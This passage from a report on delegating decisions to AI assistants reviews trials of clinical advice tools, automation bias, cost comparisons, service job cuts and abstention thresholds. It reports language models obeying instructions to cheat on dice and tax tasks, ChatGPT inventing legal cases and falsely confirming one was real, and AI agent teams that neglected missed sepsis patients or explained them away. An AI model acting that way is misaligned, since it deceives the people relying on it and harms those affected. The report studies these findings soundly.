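The officers also didn't act on a lot of good advice. Their original notes contained a safety risk in 547 visits, and the advice led them to remove or reduce it in only 118. In 362 visits, they kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model. Overall, 62% of the notes didn't change in response to the advice. Some officers had lost confidence in the tool because it recommended tests or drugs that their clinics didn't have.

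Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. Part of this gap may reflect the fact that officers mostly left their notes unchanged, rather than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the officer's notes. An officer could "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan.

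The study also had no comparison group, and the officers may have pressed the button more often for difficult patients. The ratings depended on judgement, and ten of the 37 cases with major safety concerns came from one reviewer.

Penda Health later replaced the button with a version that checks notes automatically as the officer writes them. It shows green if no action is needed, yellow for advice and red for a problem that requires review. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) studied the new design in 39,849 visits and found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, but no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Several of the researchers worked for Penda.

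Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of the automatic version in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, no effect or a small harm.

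Officers with the assistant wrote better notes. Reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Better notes may not have changed patients' results because most patients recovered anyway. A study could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions.

The researchers also examined 1,000 red alerts. A panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Many of those must have been partial responses, because there were too few complete refusals to account for the total. In this setting, ignoring good advice seems to have been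 a bigger problem than following bad advice, although a single dangerous recommendation could still do more harm than many missed improvements.

### Trials that found benefits or no detectable bias

A professional who agrees with an assistant's wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimates how often this happens with physicians. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but displayed them in only about half.

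When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians' top diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. Physicians often reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided, presumably because the cases were misleading, so counting every match as automation bias would overstate the problem. The 17-point difference could be due to over-reliance, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (P = 0.09).

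The assistant also helped physicians include the right diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this improvement was inconclusive. Physicians without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, which makes the assistant seem more useful than it would in an ordinary clinic. One of the researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

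An assistant can also interview a patient and then advise the professional. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it, and patients found it easier to communicate with the specialist.

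Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, which raised the possibility that they were copying from it. Tao and colleagues tested this by checking whether software could tell the notes of specialists who had read a report from the notes of those who hadn't. The software did little better than chance, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that the specialists weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

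The evidence on whether specialists copy the chatbot is limited. Reports and notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of the cases that the researchers compared, and in most of the remaining cases the notes were blank. If the chatbot usually suggested what a specialist would have written anyway, copying would be hard to detect. The researchers also didn't plant any errors, so the trial provides little evidence of what specialists do when the chatbot is wrong.

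In other studies, the model did better alone than physicians did with its help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those with ordinary reference materials, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but didn't test either explanation. In a later trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians using GPT-4 to decide on treatment scored higher than those without it, though they took longer.

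AI has remained much more accurate than physicians on hard cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

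Most of the Microsoft system's diagnostic accuracy came from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right. The coordination added about four points and reduced the estimated cost of tests. The physicians worked alone, although specialists or teams would usually handle such cases.

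Microsoft compared physicians to AI rather than comparing physicians with and without AI help, so the study doesn't measure reliance. It does show how much physicians could lose by rejecting the AI's advice. Under the assumption most favourable to the physicians, that they were right on every hard case the AI got wrong, they would have been right and the AI wrong in 16.8% of cases, while the AI would have been right and they wrong in 63.9%. Overruling the AI would therefore help only if physicians could tell when it was wrong.

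### Service staff and lawyers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which agents could use, edit or ignore before replying to the customer. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

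The assistant ran on an early language model, so the size of the gain is out of date. The study measured productivity but not how often agents sent customers a wrong suggestion. Quality fell slightly among the best agents. They may have sometimes accepted replies worse than their own would have been, but the fall could have other causes.

Lawyers have made some of the most visible mistakes, because their opponents and the judge read what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

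Many more cases followed, and by November 2025 a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500. That total includes people who represented themselves as well as lawyers, and it covers only the fabrications that a court noticed. It can't be used to work out how often legal professionals accept false citations, because nobody knows how many they catch before filing.

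### Experience, checking, time and order

Inexperienced people have the most to gain from an assistant's advice and seem the most likely to be misled when it is wrong. The newer support agents improved most with suggested replies, and the inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to go along with a wrong rating. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* found a similar pattern in 185 medical students. AI improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26, and the students who had done worst alone benefited most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether it had made them more accurate.

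A hospital's junior physicians could therefore improve on average with an assistant and also become the most likely source of AI-related mistakes. Giving the assistant only to senior staff would avoid some of those mistakes but lose much of the benefit.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to a machine more as its output became harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has helped more with mammograms than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on an image, but checking a suggested diagnosis may take as much reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

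Explanations can help when they are easy to check, as with a route through a maze, but they don't reliably help in medicine. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't solve the problem.

The invented legal citations show that an easy check helps only if somebody does it. Looking up a case in a legal database takes a minute or two. Asking the same assistant to confirm the citation is no substitute, because it can repeat its mistake. A law firm could use ordinary software to look up every citation before filing, but that would catch only cases that don't exist, not real cases that the brief describes wrongly.

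Time pressure is a plausible reason for skipping a check, and van Zyl cites reviews that found more automation bias when people had to decide quickly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a more complicated effect. Pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. One measure was whether they correctly judged the share to be above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the AI led them to correct a wrong judgement in 29 cases and to abandon a correct one in 38 (about 7%). That 7% rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the pathologists' estimates were further from the truth when they were in a hurry. There were too few cases for a proper statistical test.

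That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't an over-reliance rate and can't be compared directly with the much higher rates in the mammogram experiment.

Professionals can see an assistant's advice before or after making their own judgement. Deciding first gives them something to compare the advice with, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But they may then stick with their first answer. The Kenyan officers who used the 2024 tool wrote their notes before asking for its advice, and they often kept a harmful plan even when the advice was good.

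Whether physicians see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own may matter less than these concerns suggest. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested both orders in a randomised trial. *AI Consilium* reports that both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that physicians working with the AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

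## Which decisions to delegate and what delegation costs

If an AI does as well alone as a physician who uses it, a hospital might ask why the physician should make the decision. The same question arises in customer service, where an assistant answers immediately, at any hour and for little money. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month in 2024, about two thirds of its customer chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Sánchez notes that people become less vigilant with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and software doesn't get tired. Consistency is a weaker reason to delegate than it seems, because the same model often reached different results on the same return request in tests by Borkakoty and colleagues.

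### When adding a person makes the result worse

Keeping a person involved can lower accuracy, even though it seems cautious. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people helped by an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone (a standard deviation measures how widely results typically vary).

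The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One of the pooled studies found both patterns with the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
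| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, have no good way to know which of the AI's verdicts to overrule.

The pattern seems to hold for newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract their data. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide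 to any particular job, and the researchers checked only a small amount of the AI agents' work.

Some of the loss may come from how researchers set up their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies from the 2024 review and found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. In the 2026 analysis, human–AI combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Neither finding comes from an experiment that varied these features directly, but both suggest that having a person check everything the AI does makes poor use of both.

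### Comparing expected costs

A simple rule for a deployer is to choose whichever arrangement has the lowest expected cost per decision:

error rate × loss per error + running cost.

The following two examples use invented numbers. The first is the refund for Mei Davis's $54 water bottle. The second is the denial of an $8,000 insurance claim, where the loss from a wrongful denial includes the harm to a patient who goes without treatment.

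| Decision | Who decides | Error rate | Loss per error | Running cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Assistant | 6% | $54 | $0.50 | $3.74 |
| Refund | Employee | 3% | $54 | $6 | $7.62 |
| Claim denial | Assistant | 6% | $20,000 | $1 | $1,201 |
| Claim denial | Employee | 4% | $20,000 | $40 | $840 |

The assistant makes twice as many mistakes with refunds as an employee does, but the shop should still delegate them because the employee's time costs more than the extra mistakes. The two options cost the same when the loss per error equals the difference in running cost divided by the difference in error rate, which for refunds is $5.50 ÷ 0.03, or about $183. A shop with these numbers could let the assistant handle refunds below $183 and pass larger ones to staff.

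For the claim, the running costs hardly matter, and the employee is the better choice because they are more accurate. But if the assistant's error rate fell to 3%, its expected cost would be $601, and under the rule the claim would go to the assistant. When the stakes are high, it is better to delegate to whoever is more accurate, which may well be the AI in hard diagnostic cases like those in the Microsoft study.

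A deployer should also decide whether having a person check the assistant is worth the cost, based on the error rate of the two together. In the bird task, adding a person cut errors from 27% to 10%, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less per decision than 17% of the loss from an error. In the hotel task, adding a person raised errors from 27% to 31%, so the check would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

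Under this rule, a deployer also shouldn't delegate all claims decisions together. Wrongly approving a $200 claim costs the insurer $200, but if the assistant wrongly denies a claim for surgery, it may harm the patient's health. An insurer could let the assistant approve small claims by itself and send every proposed denial to an employee.

### Where the rule fails

Averages are misleading when the worst losses are rare. Suppose one refund conversation in 100,000 costs the shop $1 million, perhaps because the assistant exposes customers' payment details. That adds $10 to the expected cost of every conversation, which makes the assistant more expensive than the employee. A trial of 1,000 conversations would miss the problem 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 conversations without a case. It makes more sense to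 limit the possible loss, for example by giving the assistant no access to payment details. A small shop might also go bankrupt after one such loss, before savings from later conversations could make up for it.

An assistant can also repeat the same error across many decisions. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 claims a month with a 3% error rate. If the errors are independent, it makes about 300 a month and rarely more than 350. Now suppose an assistant usually makes no errors, but each month there is a 3% chance that a wrong rule in its documents makes every decision wrong. The average is still 300 errors a month, but a bad month has 10,000, far more than the insurer's staff could correct. Employees can share a misunderstanding too, but when many people make the decisions, someone is more likely to question the rule. With an assistant, however, a single correction fixes all future decisions.

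The rule works badly for mistakes that can't be undone unless somebody estimates the loss carefully. A shop can pay a wrongly refused refund a week later, but a patient who misses an operation may not get a second chance. Where possible, a deployer can delegate the reversible version of an action and leave the irreversible one to a person. For example, freezing a bank card is easier to reverse than cancelling it, although the lost-wallet case in the fictional bank shows that the milder action is sometimes wrong.

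The rule fails most seriously when someone else bears the harm. The $20,000 in the table is mostly the patient's loss. For the insurer, a wrongful denial saves $8,000 unless the patient challenges it. If one patient in ten appeals and wins, and each appeal costs $1,000 to handle, the insurer gains an average of $7,100 from every wrongful denial. With that figure in the rule, the expected cost per decision is −$425 for the assistant and −$244 for the employee. The insurer would then prefer the assistant partly because it makes more mistakes. That is a terrible decision even though the arithmetic is correct, and only liability, regulation or the insurer's conscience would change it.

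### Instructing a machine to cheat

A manager who wants an assistant to deny valid claims can tell it to keep costs down and let it decide how. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people become less honest when they can delegate a task this way, without explicitly asking for dishonesty.

In their first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting every roll as a six paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it.

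| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Picked example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, where people could choose whether to delegate, had similar results. Honesty was lowest where people could get the program to cheat without spelling out how. The dial exaggerates this somewhat, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and someone who turned it at random would have chosen that setting 14% of the time. But writing honest rules required six correct entries, and most people managed that, so the drop in honesty from the rules to the dial probably isn't just an effect of how the researchers counted.

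Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language, as deployers do. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. In the dice task, there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. In a second task, where participants reported earnings and a 35% tax went to the Red Cross, the difference was small. People instructing machines aimed to declare 82.9% of income, compared with 85.0% for those instructing other people.

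The larger difference was that language models obeyed instructions to cheat more often than people did. When told to cheat fully, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though the researchers paid them for complying. Language models complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the dice task. An employee ordered to deny valid claims may refuse, complain or tell a journalist, and a deployer loses that check when it replaces the employee with an obedient assistant.

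The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The findings about people are more likely to still hold. However, only a few cents were at stake and nobody risked their job by refusing, so employees who could lose their jobs might well obey more often than the volunteers did.

Reminding the models about fairness had little effect, except on GPT-4. A direct ban on misreporting the dice, added to the end of the person's instructions, worked best. The more useful lesson for deployers is probably to give assistants explicit rules rather than targets such as "reduce payouts". Somebody then has to write down which claims the assistant should deny, and other people can read those rules.

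### Skills that staff stop using

The expected-cost rule treats the employee's error rate as fixed, but people may get worse at a job they no longer do. If so, after a year of delegation the employee makes more errors, and the comparison favours the assistant by a wider margin even if the assistant has not improved. The deployer then has nobody who can take over when the assistant fails.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. These systems show what can happen when a machine takes over part of a skilled task, though they aren't virtual assistants. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced physicians in Poland did without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The physicians found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before and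 22.4% after. Sánchez treats this drop as a signal rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes during the same period.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether the harm lasts. The researchers followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often the physicians found a growth of at least 5 mm.

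| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced physicians while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the beginning, but the uncertainty is considerable. For the inexperienced physicians, the results are consistent with anything from a 21% decrease to a 34% increase in the odds of finding a growth, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

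The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted work during a period when the physicians were using AI for other patients, while Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was no longer available. Physicians may look less carefully while they are used to having help, then become careful again once they lose it. That would be reassuring for a physician who goes back to working alone, but a hospital whose AI fails suddenly would be relying on physicians who are still looking less carefully.

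AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that physicians who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies, although the study included only six physicians. Colonoscopy studies can't show whether service staff lose skills when an assistant handles the routine conversations. A new employee who sees only the hard complaints may learn faster, or may never learn the ordinary rules.

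### When a recommendation becomes the decision

An AI assistant can come close to denying insurance claims on its own, even if the insurer describes it as only recommending denials to an employee who makes the decision. An employee who must review 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which isn't enough time to read a medical file. The employee has even less reason to disagree if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written explanation and a manager's approval.

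*From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites research on what clinicians need for real oversight. Besides being present, they need the knowledge to judge the advice, the authority to depart from it, enough attention to spare and a chance to intervene while it still matters.

Giving people more time may not be enough to keep wrong advice from misleading them. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants judged whether faces matched, with help from a simulated recognition system. Even with this help, the average participant was less accurate than the system alone, because people missed its rare errors and overturned some of its correct decisions. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy however much time they had, and greater time pressure didn't make them accept more of the system's errors.

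This doesn't always happen. Clinical officers in Kenya frequently ignored their assistant, even when it was right, so a deployer has to find out what its own staff do. A 99% agreement rate could mean that the assistant is excellent or that nobody is reading the files, and the deployer can only find out which by having a sample of decisions independently reviewed. If nobody is reading the files, the insurer pays for an employee without reducing errors, and the employee may be blamed for decisions they had no real chance to change.

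### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Delegation is also hard to reverse once the people who used to do the work have left. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia both changed course in 2025 after relying more heavily on AI in customer service. Their later actions make it hard to argue that these cases prove replacing service staff doesn't work, though people often cite them as proof.

Klarna launched its assistant in early 2024 and claimed that it did the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, after the company had stopped most hiring, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that the approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again, as Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. He blamed too much attention to cost and said that customers should always be able to reach a person. But Klarna kept the assistant, and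 it hoped that its new remote workers would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

Klarna has added a way for customers to reach a person, but it is delegating more to AI than before. By early 2026, the company said its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra. Klarna reported that its total headcount at the end of 2025 was 49% lower than three years earlier. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Siemiatkowski expects headcount to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, mostly because Klarna won't replace people who leave. In November 2026, the company announced another assistant, which shops, handles returns and makes bookings for customers. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* describes it as drafting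 emails for the customer's approval.

Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts more fully, at least at first. In July 2025, it announced that a new voice bot had made 45 customer-service jobs unnecessary. It said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, said calls were rising and took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank had to concede that calls were rising, and that managers had offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones. In August, the bank apologised and said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to the Cootamundra Herald.

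The bank could correct its mistake cheaply because it found out within weeks, when staff could still keep their jobs or take voluntary redundancy. If they had already left, the bank would have had to recruit and train replacements while customers waited on the line.

A year later, the bank was cutting many more jobs. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* cites July 2026 reports that the bank had eliminated hundreds of chat-support jobs at Nutun, a Johannesburg contractor. By May, the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* reports that one insider estimated annual savings in the tens of millions, and that the bank said it had hired more than 140 people for its Australian contact centres since the start of the year.

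The "nine in ten" figure may overstate how well the chatbot works, because a conversation can end without an employee when the customer gives up. T-Tech's trial used a better measure by checking whether customers came back within 48 hours. Still, the bank seems to have had a much stronger case for cutting jobs in 2026 than in 2025. Its first mistake was to cut jobs because of a claimed fall in calls. Running the bot alongside a full staff for a few months would have exposed the mistake. The 2026 cuts will be harder to undo, since the contractor would have to rebuild a team of hundreds.

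### Teams of assistants

Some organizations now divide a job among several assistants. One might talk to the customer, another check the policy and a third issue the refund. Each can do its part correctly without any of them checking whether the refund should be issued.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this problem in software development, using five of Anthropic's models. In one task, the model had to build a tool that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in a test group of 100 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even with no false alarms. The researchers wanted to see which goal the model would sacrifice.

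One study compared a single model working alone with a team of nine copies, made up of a manager and eight programmers who each built one part of the software. When the task was to build a tool for catching sepsis, the teams tended to put saving money ahead of catching sick patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's tool caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the tool the model built alone. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models don't always show larger gaps. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or from how the team did on another task.

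Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people may fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Team members were less likely to test the finished tool or notice the missed patients. When they noticed, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else. On the sepsis task, the model alone caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the team, averaged across the five models. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the tool, discovered harm and tried to fix it, four points of that difference remained.

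That analysis is only suggestive. The language model that assessed the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased it toward finding neglect in the runs that went badly, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Having the programmers or the manager review each part didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The table shows the effects of other changes on the sepsis task.

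| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Shared group chat | 13 points (could be chance) |
| Written safety requirements from the manager | 15 points |
| One programmer responsible for the safety of the whole tool | 26 points |
| Safety requirements and a responsible programmer | 32 points |

The responsible programmer could change any part of the tool, including parts that other members had written. The written requirements didn't lead to more testing, so they seem to have worked differently, by making each member more cautious. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy on both software tasks, though for Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap in the news task. A similar combination worked best when teams using Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals.

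All of the models came from one company, and none of the teams dealt with customers. For a refund, the nearest equivalent would be one assistant responsible for checking the whole transaction against the policy, with the power to stop the payment. An assistant that can only comment on the others' work is closer to the reviewers, who made little difference.

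## Refusing to answer, handing over to people and human approval

A deployer that lets an assistant answer customers or issue refunds has several ways to prevent or remedy mistakes. The assistant can decline to answer or pass the conversation to a person. An employee can approve an action before it takes effect or review it afterwards, and the deployer can undo a wrong action or pay for the harm. Early controls prevent more harm than late ones, but they also hold up many requests the assistant would have handled correctly.

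### Answering only above a threshold

Abstention means the assistant declines to answer or advise. In the simplest version, software gives each draft answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the assistant sends the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case rather than risk an error.

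Coverage is the share of requests the assistant answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines them as

coverage = (C + E) ÷ N and selective risk = E ÷ (C + E),

where C is the number of correct answers, E the number of wrong ones and N the number of requests.

Suppose a shop's assistant gets 10,000 requests a month. An employee needs six minutes for each request the assistant passes on, and gets 3% of them wrong. These numbers are invented:

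| | No threshold | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the assistant answers | 10,000 | 8,500 | 6,000 |
| Coverage | 100% | 85% | 60% |
| Assistant's wrong answers | 1,000 | 510 | 120 |
| Selective risk | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Requests for staff | 0 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Staff hours | 0 | 150 | 400 |
| Staff's wrong answers | 0 | 45 | 120 |
| All wrong answers | 1,000 | 555 | 240 |

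The lower threshold prevents 445 wrong answers for 150 hours of staff time, or about 20 minutes each. Raising it to 0.9 prevents another 315 but takes 250 more hours, or about 48 minutes each. The increase takes longer per error because the assistant would have answered 84% of those extra 2,500 requests correctly. If an hour of staff time costs $30, preventing each of the additional errors costs about $24, which is a low price for a disputed bank charge but a high one for a question about opening hours.

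The shop also needs enough staff for the threshold it sets. If it has only 150 staff hours available and sets the threshold at 0.9, 2,500 customers a month will wait in a queue or get no answer.

A deployer can choose a threshold by testing the assistant on past requests with known answers. Suppose 600 answers score at least 0.9, and 12 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.2%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes choosing the most permissive threshold for which the upper limit on the error rate, rather than the observed rate, meets the deployer's target. With a target of 3%, the deployer in this example would need a stricter threshold or a larger sample.

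### Why confidence scores mislead

A score is calibrated if, for example, answers that score 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't show which threshold is safe. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the error rate of a threshold chosen from a limited sample as a separate statistical question. If a deployer tries fifty thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors, its low error count is probably partly due to chance.

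A confidence score may also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a score that small language models produced by checking their own answers. When Qwen-7B answered only the 80% of school science questions with the highest scores, its error rate fell from 36.9% to 27.1%. On questions about common misconceptions, the same method cut errors only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simple score based on the model's own probabilities did better, at 37.5%. These error rates are a poor guide to current assistants, which are far more capable. But a score that works for questions about parcel tracking may not work for questions about cancellation fees.

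Some errors don't lower the assistant's confidence score. An assistant working from last year's returns policy may give the same wrong answer every time, with high confidence. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that asks the assistant twice and compares the answers, but it won't catch this kind of error.

Deployers therefore also use fixed rules that ignore the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person taking part above a set value or when the people affected are vulnerable. A bank might pass to staff every report of fraud, every refund above $200 and every customer who mentions a bereavement. Ordinary software can enforce the refund limit exactly. The other rules are harder to apply because the software has to recognise fraud or distress from what a customer types, and people in difficulty often don't mention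 it. Fixed rules also send staff easy requests, such as a bereaved customer's question about opening hours.

An assistant that answers too much can also put customers off using chatbots again. In a survey by Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Gartner advises companies to start with the types of request the assistant reliably resolves, then expand.

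### How people respond when the assistant declines to advise

Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) recruited 600 people online and analysed data from 455, after excluding those who failed checks for bots, attention or understanding of the instructions. Each participant made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

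The AI gave 213 participants advice on every decision. The other 242 read that it would give advice when its input was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. The researchers chose those two at random, not because the AI's advice would have been weaker. All the advice it gave was correct. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

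| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

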